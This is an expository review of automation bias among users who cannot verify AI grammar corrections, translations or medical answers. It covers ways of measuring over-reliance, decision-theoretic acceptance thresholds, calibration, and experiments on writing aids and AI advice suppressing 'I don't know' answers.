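# Deference to AI feedback by users who cannot verify its corrections

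## The user who cannot check a correction

Many people who use AI to correct their grammar, translate documents, suggest diagnoses or answer factual questions cannot tell whether the output is right, and accept it anyway. Researchers have studied this deference for decades, first among pilots and later among doctors, students and users of machine translation, mostly calling it automation bias or over-reliance.

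Three users will serve as examples. An engineer whose first language is Korean is writing a report in English, and a grammar checker suggests a different verb. The engineer wrote the sentence by ear and knows no grammar rule to check the suggestion against. A doctor in an American hospital is sending home a patient who reads only Chinese. The doctor, who can't read Chinese, runs the discharge instructions through a translation program and must decide whether to give the patient the result. Someone with chest pain and no medical training describes the symptoms to a chatbot, and the reply gives a strained muscle as the likely cause.

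Users cannot verify a suggestion if they lack the knowledge, language or means to tell whether it is right by the time they must act on it. A suggestion is any correction, translation, diagnosis or answer that an AI system offers and a user may accept or reject. For example, a clinician may have a discharge sheet translated by AI into a language they don't read. If the patient is leaving today, the clinician cannot verify the translation, even if a bilingual colleague could check it tomorrow.

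### Unable to check, or able and not checking

People miss plenty of wrong output that they could have looked up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the page and a web-search button below it, and logged which pages they opened. Of these people, 82 opened a source other than an AI tool for all six questions. Another 63 never opened one, though some of them asked the chatbot or another AI tool further questions. Those 63 had a search engine one click away, which the doctor with the Chinese page does not have.

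Automation bias usually means the tendency to follow automated advice in place of one's own checking or judgement. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue for a narrower sense, in which evidence against the advice must have been within the user's reach. A pilot who follows an automated navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly contradict it, but only makes an error if nothing in the cockpit does. They count evidence as within reach if a person with the expertise their role requires could recognise the contradiction by making the effort. Evidence that exists but is too hard to obtain does not count.

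The doctor who hands over a bad translation when no interpreter is available shows no automation bias by that test, because the doctor has no way to see the mistake on the page. If an interpreter were free in the next room, handing it over unchecked would be something like negligence, which is how Jovchevski and colleagues describe the "weak" form of the bias, where the user never tries to verify. In the "strong" form, the user takes in the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway.

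One objection is that such a user may reasonably trust the system more than their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust means relying on a system beyond what it can do, however unsure the user feels. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system's data underrepresent gig workers but still defers to the system about a gig worker. The reply is convincing for the loan officer, but less convincing for people who don't know where the system fails, and users who cannot verify its corrections are usually in that position. Jovchevski and colleagues also grant that deference can be rational where a system reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot check.

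A reminder to double-check may help someone who has stopped checking, but it does nothing for the doctor, who needs an interpreter or at least a tool that translates the Chinese back into a language the doctor can read.

How much a user can check varies, though. The same doctor can check an AI diagnosis of pneumonia against the examination, the blood results, the X-ray and other patients. With the Chinese sheet, the doctor can perhaps confirm that the dose still reads 500, but little else. The person with chest pain can tell whether the chatbot has the symptoms right, but has no basis for judging whether the cause is a strained muscle or a heart attack.

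Participants in experiments fall at different points on this scale. In Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), *Should I Share this Translation?*, the 73 English speakers who judged Spanish translations rated their own Spanish at 1.83 out of 5 on average, which is low but above the minimum. Spanish also shares a lot of vocabulary with English, so they could recognize more than they would have in Chinese. Having the means to check does not guarantee the ability either. Among the people Yazan and colleagues tracked, opening ordinary web pages did not predict more correct answers.

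### False alarms and misses

A system that checks someone's work can raise a false alarm, marking something correct as wrong, or it can miss an error. It raises a false alarm if the engineer writes "The staff are meeting on Monday", which is good British English, and it suggests changing "are" to "is". It misses an error if it leaves "I look forward to meet you" unmarked.

A false alarm can lead a user to spoil a good sentence, which the literature on automation calls an error of commission. After a miss, the user leaves the mistake in place because no warning appeared, an error of omission. Mosier and colleagues' 1998 definition of automation bias, drawn from research on pilots, includes both kinds of error.

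Studies rarely use the words "false alarm" and "miss", and the term "false positive" can mean either one. In work on spelling and grammar checkers, a false positive is a false alarm, because the software detected an error that was not there. In work on essay scoring it is usually a miss, because the software is detecting correct answers. Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, studied a program that looked for six key ideas in pupils' science essays, and counted a false positive whenever the program credited an idea that the essay lacked. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, likewise use the term for wrong answers marked right.

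Dey and colleagues report that pupils acted on less than a quarter of the false positives, which were gaps in their essays that the program had wrongly marked as filled. Someone who takes "false positive" in the spell-checker sense, as an error flagged where there is none, would misread the result as pupils sensibly ignoring unfair criticism.

The pupils' feedback chart also had a column headed "My Confidence", which gave the program's estimate of how accurate each verdict was. This is an uncertainty display, meaning any sign of the system's doubt, from a percentage to a hedged phrase. Its usefulness depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct outputs. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it labels 80% certain are right. Some authors, including Jovchevski and colleagues, also speak of calibrated trust, which is a property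 of the user.

### Three measures of the same hundred decisions

Over-reliance means accepting wrong suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that both are behaviors, unlike trust, which is an attitude. A tired translator may distrust a tool but use its output anyway so they can go home.

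Counting over-reliance is harder than defining it. Studies mostly report one of these figures:

- the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong suggestions that users accept;
- the change in accuracy against a comparison group that had no AI system;
- the share of correct decisions that users switched to incorrect ones after seeing a suggestion.

These are not rough versions of one another, as an invented example shows. Ten people with very little English each judge whether ten sentences are correct. They answer alone, then see a grammar checker's verdict, then give a final answer. Alone, they do no better than chance. The checker is right about 60 of the 100 sentences.

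| Checker's verdict | Answer alone | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | 10 |
| Wrong | Correct | Incorrect | 10 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Incorrect | 20 |
| Right | Correct | Correct | 30 |
| Right | Incorrect | Correct | 15 |
| Right | Incorrect | Incorrect | 15 |

The final answer matched the checker in 30 of the 40 cases where the checker was wrong, a wrong-acceptance rate of 75%. Accuracy still rose to 55 correct answers, compared with the roughly 50 that a group guessing without the checker would get. The group changed 10 of its 50 initially correct answers to incorrect ones, a switching rate of 20%. These results all come from the same table, but the first is alarming, the second mildly encouraging and the third middling.

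The measures diverge because each picks up something besides deference. Of the 30 wrong acceptances, 20 came from people who had already chosen the same wrong answer before they saw the checker. Ibrahim and colleagues object that agreement rates in general cannot separate reliance from a user's own judgement that happens to match the system's. Accuracy depends heavily on how good the system is. If the checker improved and got 80 sentences right, while users still gave way in half the cases where it contradicted them, the wrong-acceptance rate would stay at 75%, but the gain in accuracy would triple to 15 points and the share of correct answers lost would fall to 10%. Those two measures would improve even though users were no better at spotting a bad verdict.

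These users cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones in either version. They accept 75% of right suggestions (45 of 60), the same rate as for wrong ones, so their discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is zero. This is expected of people who cannot verify suggestions, and measuring it requires both acceptance rates. Two other common measures do not take into account whether the suggestions are right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system, here 75 of 100, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer, here 25 of 50.

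Even a "change in accuracy" can be measured from different baselines. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025) compares the same participants before and after they saw the AI feedback. A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, compares radiologists given wrong suggestions with the same radiologists given right ones. In the invented data, the gain over the comparison group is 5 points. For only the sentences the checker got wrong, accuracy falls 25 points from before to after (50% to 25%). Accuracy is 50 points lower with wrong verdicts than with right ones (25% versus 75%).

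The word "over-reliance" has the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted every wrong final decision that followed wrong advice. Another ten used a stricter scheme, which considers only cases where the user and the system first disagreed and one of them was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the strict scheme, so a user who was already wrong and stayed wrong does not count as over-reliant. Ki and colleagues first define over-reliance broadly, as accepting incorrect advice, but then measure it as the share of all cases in which the user switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. In the table above, over-reliance is 30 cases in 40 under the broad definition, 10 in 20 under the strict one, and 10 in 100 as a share of all cases.

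Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour-cell percentages with AI help. In 67 cases the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's, and in 38 of those their own had been right. Those 38 cases are 7% of all estimates, or 57% of the switches. Neither figure is a wrong-acceptance rate, because calculating that requires knowing how many of the AI's estimates were wrong.

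The switching measure has another drawback for users who cannot verify corrections, because it requires them to make a decision before seeing advice. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 asked people to answer first. Ordinary tools seldom work that way, and the doctor has no initial Chinese draft to switch from. Ki and colleagues avoid this problem by asking English speakers whether a translation is safe to share, which they can at least attempt to answer, and asking again after showing them some evidence of the translation's quality.

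All of these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. The person with chest pain may accept the explanation of a strained muscle, ignore the advice to see a doctor within the week, and ask four more questions that change the chatbot's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures depend on having a single suggestion with a known right answer, and propose tracking what users adopt over a whole conversation and whether they reached their goal.

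### Kinds of evidence

We can work out in theory when users benefit from accepting unchecked advice if we know how often they and the system are each right. But we have to observe people to learn whether they behave that way.

Controlled experiments come closest to an answer, because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong, often because they planted the errors, and can randomly assign people to see them. These experiments are less realistic, though. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments relied on laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, and that seven only simulated the AI system. Planted errors also tend to be frequent. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a higher error rate than any hospital would tolerate for long. An overall loss of accuracy under such conditions is therefore weak evidence about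 the tools people actually use. The wrong-acceptance rate probably carries over better, although people who keep running into errors may grow warier than they would be at work.

Logs of tools in use come from real users with real stakes. They can show which suggestions people accepted but seldom which were wrong, so someone has to grade the suggestions afterwards. What the user would have done without the tool usually stays unknown.

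Reported cases can show how a single error reached the person it harmed, but they cannot show how often errors occur, because unnoticed errors go unreported. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Other lawyers can catch such an error by looking up the citations, but a mistranslated discharge sheet may never be read by anyone who has both the English and the Chinese.

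## What theory says such a user should do

Suppose a right suggestion improves the engineer's report by *b* and a wrong one damages it by *c*, both compared with leaving the sentence alone. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being right, accepting it improves the report by *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and rejecting it changes nothing. So the engineer should accept whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*).

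If a wrong correction does three times as much harm as a right one does good (*b* = 1, *c* = 3), the threshold is 75%. If a mistranslated dose does thirty times as much harm as a good translation does good, it is about 97%. The threshold also depends on the alternative. It drops when no interpreter is coming and the patient will otherwise go home with a page of English, because a right translation is then worth much more. Working out *b* and *c* takes effort. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) call this work "judgment" and account for the effort it takes in their economic model of choosing between a risky action and a safe one when AI supplies the prediction.

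Now suppose the grammar checker makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and the engineer cannot tell which. As far as the engineer knows, each suggestion has an 80% chance of being right, which is above the 75% break-even point, so the engineer should accept them all. That yields 80 − 60 = +20, and all 20 errors end up in the report. If only 70 were right, accepting everything would yield −20, and the engineer should reject everything. With 80 right, accepting a random half yields only +10 on average, and randomly rejecting one in five, to match the checker's error rate, yields +16. Choosing among the suggestions helps only if the engineer's choices are related to which ones are right.

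A perfectly rational user can therefore accept 100% of wrong corrections. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the same point with the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the system when it is wrong, that is a mistake under the "outcome-graded" definition of reliance but not under the "strategy-graded" one, because the system was far more likely to be right. Strategy grading is the fairer way to judge users, but it doesn't reduce the harm from the errors they accept.

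### Labels that separate right from wrong

The engineer can do better if each suggestion carries a calibrated confidence label. Suppose 60 suggestions are labeled "95%" and 40 are labeled "57.5%", so that 57 of the 60 are right and 23 of the 40. Accepting only the 95% group gains 57 and loses 9 from the 3 errors, for a net of +48. The engineer then refuses 23 right suggestions, but accepting the weaker group would gain 23 and lose 51. The wrong-acceptance rate falls to 15%, while the engineer still accepts 71% of right suggestions.

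A label of "80%" on every suggestion is also perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the 100 are right, but it gives the engineer no way to choose among them.

If the checker labels the weak group "90%", an engineer who believes the label will also accept those 40 suggestions. The engineer expects to gain 24 points but loses 28.

| Labels shown | What the engineer accepts | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Total |
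|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 80 | 20 | +20 |
| "80%" on all 100 | Everything | 80 | 20 | +20 |
| "95%" on 60, "57.5%" on 40 | The 60 | 57 | 3 | +48 |
| "95%" on 60, "90%" on 40 | Everything | 80 | 20 | +20 |

The labels in the last row still separate right from wrong as well as those in the row above, because the same 60 suggestions have the higher number. Someone who graded a few hundred suggestions would learn that those labelled "90%" are right only slightly more than half the time, and would recover the 48 points. The engineer can't grade them, so bad calibration harms this user more than an expert.

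Researchers use different measures for calibration and separation. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of suggestions that are right. It is 13 points for the set with "95%" and "90%" labels and zero for the other two sets. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right suggestion has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing and the flat "80%" label score 0.5, and both two-group sets score 0.78.

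*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports both measurements for a task in which an AI model had to pick out puzzle pieces from a person's description. The model's probabilities for its own actions averaged 97%, but it picked the right piece only 53% of the time, a calibration error of 0.44. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the error fell to 0.15. The AUROC of those answers was still only 0.65, so although they were fairly well calibrated, they were poor at picking out the mistakes.

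Even a good label affects what the engineer should do only at some ratios of harm to benefit. If a wrong correction did as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 50% and the engineer should accept both groups. If it did thirty times as much harm, as with the mistranslated dose, even the 95% group would fall below the threshold, and the engineer should reject both.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this kind of calculation to measure reliance. They define the reliance level as how often a user follows the system when the two disagree, and over-reliance as a level higher than a perfectly rational user would choose. They compare the user with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the best anyone could do by always following the same party, which is +20 here. The benchmark is the best a rational user could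 do by choosing case by case, which is +48 here.

That leaves 28 points to win or lose. An engineer who sees the good labels but still accepts everything loses all 28 by relying too much. One who accepts the right number of suggestions, 60, but takes 50 from the strong group and 10 from the weak one, scores +33. Guo and colleagues would call the missing 15 points discrimination loss, because the engineer accepted the right number of suggestions but some of the wrong ones. Telling users how accurate the system is may correct how much they rely on it, but it cannot show them which suggestions to refuse.

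Guo and colleagues developed the measure because the usual definition, which counts accepted errors as over-reliance, leads to contradictory conclusions. People working with AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers examine why people do worse than the AI, they find mostly accepted errors and conclude that people follow it too much. Like the switching rate, though, Guo and colleagues' measure requires knowing what the user would have decided alone.

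### When a second check helps

Without labels, a user can have a second checker review each suggestion. How much this helps depends on how often the second checker rejects the first one's errors. Suppose it approves 90% of the right suggestions and 10% of the wrong ones. Accepting only what it approves lets through 72 right suggestions and 2 wrong ones, worth +66. But if the developers trained both checkers on mostly the same text, the second may approve 90% of the wrong suggestions too. Then 72 right and 18 wrong get through, worth +18, and a suggestion that both checkers approve is still only 80% likely to be right. The engineer would have done slightly better by accepting everything, and would have saved the effort of the second check.

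Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between experts, proves the general result. If advisers X and Y both endorse a claim H, the strength of the evidence for H is the product of two ratios:

P(X endorses | H true) / P(X endorses | H false) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, H true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, H false)

The left-hand ratio is the evidence from X alone, and the right-hand ratio is what Y adds. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time in both cases. Goldman compares such advisers to a guru's followers, whose number is no reason to believe the guru. In the example above, the right-hand ratio is 9 for the independent checker and 1 for the similarly trained one.

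Translating a text back into English with the same program is a dependent check of this sort. Asking a second chatbot can be one too, depending on how the user asks. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that language models shift towards an answer when told that an expert has endorsed it, whether or not it is right, and that they shift further the more senior the expert. They also become more confident in the resulting errors, and models built to reason step by step are about as susceptible. The endorsers in that study were people, from students to professors and board-certified physicians, but it is reasonable to expect a similar effect when a user mentions another AI's diagnosis. The person with chest pain would do better to describe the symptoms to the second chatbot without mentioning the first one's diagnosis, although this does not guard against errors that both chatbots learned from the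 same material.

### Choosing an adviser without being an expert

The engineer in these examples knows that 80 of every 100 suggestions are right. Real users who cannot check suggestions cannot count how many are right, so they need some other reason to trust the system.

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe an expert without having any of the expert's evidence. It is enough for a layperson to have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, even if the layperson could not carry out, assess or follow the inquiry. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts also defer to one another in this way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

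Hardwig admits that someone who cannot judge an expert's reasons usually cannot judge who is an expert either, though they can spot the more obvious quacks. Asking other experts to vouch for the first only means relying on them as well. If the experts disagree and no ranking of them settles the disagreement, the layperson must suspend judgement or pick a side on non-rational grounds.

Goldman is less pessimistic, arguing that a novice can have reasons to trust one expert over another even without knowing the experts' own reasons. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He meant these for judging human experts, and not all of them apply to AI.

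Arguments are the kind of evidence that carries over worst to AI. Goldman's novice cannot assess most of an expert's premises, so he has to judge by which expert can answer the other's objections and, much less reliably, by who does it more quickly and smoothly. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right. Peskoff and Stewart (2023) had ten specialists assess two models' answers to 100 questions, and the answers were consistently cohesive and concise but mixed in accuracy. Those models are long out of date, but even if newer models make fewer errors, their fluency would not help users spot the ones that remain. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems do not show the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal when a human expert is out of their depth. Displaying a chatbot's reasoning may not help, since according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden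 Understanding* (2026) it makes the chatbot seem to have superior knowledge and encourages users to defer.

Agreement is worth something only if the systems make different mistakes, and an ordinary user has little way of finding out whether they do.

Credentials work better, at least for narrow tools. A hospital or regulator can test a fixed version of a program that reads chest X-rays. Lange thinks rigorously validated imaging systems come close to deserving deference, though few other current systems do. Chatbots are harder to certify. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that no single reliability figure can describe them, because their accuracy changes with the model, the latest update, the topic and the wording of the question. The person with chest pain therefore can't infer *p* for the answer they received from a high average score.

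Magnus goes further and denies that a chatbot could ever be an authority, because it has a model of text but not of the world. This argument is weaker now. One of Magnus's examples is a chatbot that said invented court cases were real when it couldn't look them up, whereas *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that trusting one automatically is unjustified. DuVall also finds Goldman's definition of an expert, as someone with many true beliefs and the skill to apply them, outdated for language models. The acceptance rule avoids that dispute because it requires only the share of right answers.

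On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts, but the companies that sell them have many. A user can easily find out who owns a chatbot but will struggle to tell whether the owner's interests have affected a particular answer.

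Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because novices can sometimes see for themselves whether an expert was right. Ordinary people today cannot say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Someone who knows nothing about engines can see that the mechanic got the car to start. Users who cannot verify an AI's suggestions rarely see whether they were right. The engineer's colleagues read past the wrong verb without comment, and the doctor may never learn how the patient understood the discharge sheet. The person with chest pain may find out only when it is too late to help.

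Someone else can keep the record, though. If a hospital has bilingual staff grade a sample of its translations, the doctor has a usable *p* as long as the program and the type of document stay the same. Marchal and colleagues likewise want trust in AI agents to rest on demonstrated competence and testable claims.

*No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* objects more broadly that Goldman's criteria are useful, but novices would need real expertise to apply them deeply enough to escape scepticism. This seems right about arguments and agreement, but less persuasive about a track record kept by competent graders. The user would still have to trust the graders, as in Hardwig's chain.

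Suppose the user does find a system that deserves trust. Some philosophers hold that an authority's verdict should then replace the user's own reasons entirely, a view called preemptionism. The argument is that mixing in a worse judgement lowers accuracy, as it would if the engineer kept overruling an 80% checker by ear. Lange prefers to defer by default but hold back in four situations:

- the question falls outside the area where the system has proved reliable;
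- the system shows bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable source disagrees;
- the user knows something relevant that the system probably did not consider.

Users who cannot verify a suggestion can still use information that the AI lacks. An engineer whose sentence the AI has corrected knows what it was supposed to mean, and a person asking about chest pain may have a family history of heart disease that never came up in the chat.

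### Explanations and the cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They give the example of a maze. If an AI system answers only that the maze has a way out, a person must trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. Most explanations in experiments don't allow this kind of check. They show which words or facts most influenced the system's answer, but a system can rely on sensible-looking factors and still be wrong.

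In support, they tally 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the system's answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow this, and 21 of them showed no such gain. The remaining three did show a gain, but people also achieved one without an explanation, when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

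Using the payoffs from the grammar example, suppose a check always settles whether a suggestion is right but reduces the engineer's payoff by *k*. The engineer should check a suggestion they would otherwise accept if *k* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*, the expected harm the check prevents, and one they would otherwise reject if *k* is less than *pb*. With the good labels, these limits are 0.15 for the 95% group and 0.575 for the 57.5% group. If *k* is 0.3, the engineer should accept the 95% group unchecked and check the 57.5% group, for a total of +59, compared with +50 for checking all 100 suggestions.

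For a user who cannot verify, *k* is prohibitively high, and a useful explanation lowers it. The explanation has to lower it for that particular user, because verification takes some knowledge of the task, as Fok and Weld acknowledge. If the grammar checker cites the rule that "look forward to" takes an "-ing" form, the engineer can look the rule up, but a note in Chinese about the choice of a Chinese word would not help the doctor.

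Guo and colleagues point out that explanations cannot change what a perfectly rational user does, because they add no information beyond the case and the recommendation, which that user already fully understands. This fits the view that explanations help real people by saving them work. Easy verification can make even a bad system useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who classifies 50% of images correctly alone gets 55% right with a system that is right only 10% of the time, provided the person can always tell when the system is right.

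The tally is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only five successes and because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were published. They classified some written rationales as allowing verification and others as not allowing it.

An explanation that can't confirm an answer can still sometimes give the user a reason to distrust it. For example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer might highlight a spot outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept this but think it is rare, because systems often go wrong for plausible reasons.

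Users who learn where a system tends to fail pose a more serious challenge. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which descriptions of a system's typical failures helped users catch its errors in three domains. Such descriptions work more like the labels that split the 100 suggestions into a strong group and a weak one than like a check on any individual answer. The finding doesn't refute Fok and Weld, because their theory concerns explanations of single answers, and they also mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. But it does give users another way to become more selective, which is simply to recognise the kind of case in which the system does badly.

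## Experiments on writing aids and factual questions

In an experiment published in 2005, Dennis Galletta, an information-systems professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues tested Microsoft Word's grammar checker on students. Skilled writers fell for its false alarms just as weaker ones did. The researchers had expected skilled writers to be good at recognising where the checker does badly, for instance with a surname that ends in "s".

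### Word's checker and a business letter

Galletta and colleagues had 65 students edit a business letter in Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five places where it flagged correct text. The researchers divided the students into strong and weak writers by their verbal scores on admissions tests, then counted the errors left in each edited letter.

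The checker helped both strong and weak writers with the errors it flagged correctly, and it brought the weak writers up to the level of the strong ones. When it flagged correct passages as errors, both groups did worse than without the checker because they spoiled those passages, and verbal skill made no significant difference. Strong writers corrected more of the errors the checker missed than weak writers did, but only when it was off. With it on, they left about twice as many of these errors in the letter as strong writers working without it.

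Strong writers seem to have checked less carefully for errors when a program was also checking, which would explain the result for misses. Weaker writers may also make less effort. In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, poor spellers were more likely than good ones to say that they put less effort into spelling when they had a spell checker. The checker reduced spelling errors in that experiment but not homophone errors, such as "witch" for "which".

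The students' acceptance of false alarms is more puzzling, because they often knew enough to reject them. *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness*, a CBS News article, quotes a sentence that Galletta gave to undergraduates: "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." Word treated the surname as a plural and suggested "have", but didn't flag "rolls", which should be "roles". Almost any fluent speaker who stopped to think would keep "has".

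A likely reason is that verbal skill mostly helps people notice errors, and with a false alarm the program has already picked out the words and proposed a change. The writer only has to decide whether to overrule it, which depends more on confidence and effort than on vocabulary. Galletta and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people find computers credible and are glad to avoid the work.

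The experiment may also understate how much skill protects people. With 65 students in four groups, it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for strong writers. The undergraduates classed as "weak" scored at least 460 but below 570 out of 800 on the verbal part of the SAT, so even they had a reasonable command of English. The Korean engineer would know less English than any of them, and so be less able to recognize a false alarm.

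A newer experiment with an AI writing assistant gives weak evidence in the same direction. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote cover letters after receiving either a "functional" explanation of the assistant (roughly, what it does) or a "structural" one (how it works). The structural group's letters contained more errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation. Neither the type of explanation nor the writer's native language had a statistically significant effect on how many erroneous suggestions people accepted, but with about 48 participants the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

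People often quote more dramatic figures for Word's checker. According to CBS News, strong writers made 5 errors on average without the checker and 16 with it, and weak writers made 12.3 and 17. Those averages come from 33 undergraduates, who may be the undergraduate half of the 65 students, and should not be treated as the results of the full experiment. They also combine different kinds of error. The letter that the 65 students edited had only 15 planted items, so averages of 16 and 17 must have included something else. In the full experiment, the checker helped with the errors it flagged correctly, although these averages suggest that it simply made everyone worse.

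### An aid that states its own odds

*Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement* (2025), an article in *Behaviour & Information Technology*, examines whether people's trust in an AI aid and belief in their own ability affect how well they make judgements about language with its help. The article grew out of a 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, which reports five experiments on spelling and grammar. Participants judged which of two similar sentences was better, or whether a single sentence was correct. An imperfect aid gave them its verdict and an estimate of how likely that verdict was to be right.

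The thesis uses signal detection theory, which separates discrimination, the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, from willingness to accept advice. Someone who accepts 80% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones discriminates as well as someone who accepts 50% of right ones and 20% of wrong ones, but is much more willing to accept advice.

Trust and belief in one's own ability both affected performance less than earlier research had suggested, though belief in one's own ability may matter more when the aid's advice is weak and people have to rely on their own skills. A more reliable aid improved performance and made people more willing to accept its advice. But they still underused even a highly reliable aid, whereas people in Galletta's experiment relied too much on the checker.

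Participants in the thesis also recognised how accurate the aid was without being told which answers were right, but they could partly verify its suggestions. They were more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of which sentences they understood and could see how often the aid's answers matched theirs on those sentences. The doctor with the Chinese discharge sheet doesn't understand any of its sentences well enough to make this comparison.

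### When advice replaces "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit that they don't know an answer when AI advice is available. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually make up an answer.

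In the first experiment, people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people who could not. The tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with recorded answers. This time the rates were 3% and 44%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results as shares of all questions.

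| How the AI's advice appeared | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, payment rule repeated at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, payment rule repeated at each question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
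| Automatically, payment rule repeated at each question | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically, payment rule repeated at each question | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three experiments, unpaid participants got 27.5% of answers right without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment in the top two rows, the AI raised the share of questions that unpaid participants answered wrongly from 55% to 89%. Just under half of that increase came from questions they would otherwise have declined to answer, and the rest from questions they would otherwise have got right.

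Participants with the AI were also far more confident. Everyone in that experiment rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it, while those paid for accuracy averaged 37.7 without it and 73.5 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how many people copied the suggestions, but most appear to have done so, judging by the scores. Two of the 18 recorded suggestions, a green turtle and a white uniform with blue trim, contained an answer that counts as correct under the scoring rules. Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore score between 6% and 11%, depending on whether the blue trim disqualified the uniform. The actual score of 9.2% falls within that range.

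Paying participants helped a little. Paid participants asked the AI for help on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 when the researchers repeated the payment rule each time. With the AI available, payment raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments, and the share of declined questions by about 6 points in the last two. The researchers found no sign that access to AI weakened the effect of payment on declining, although they had predicted it would.

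A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so people should have answered only if they thought they had at least an even chance of being right. In the experiment in the top two rows, paid participants with the AI lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, while those without it lost about 7 cents. Declining every question would have cost nothing, so people guessed too often even without the AI, and having it made their losses much larger.

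### Problems that people could have solved

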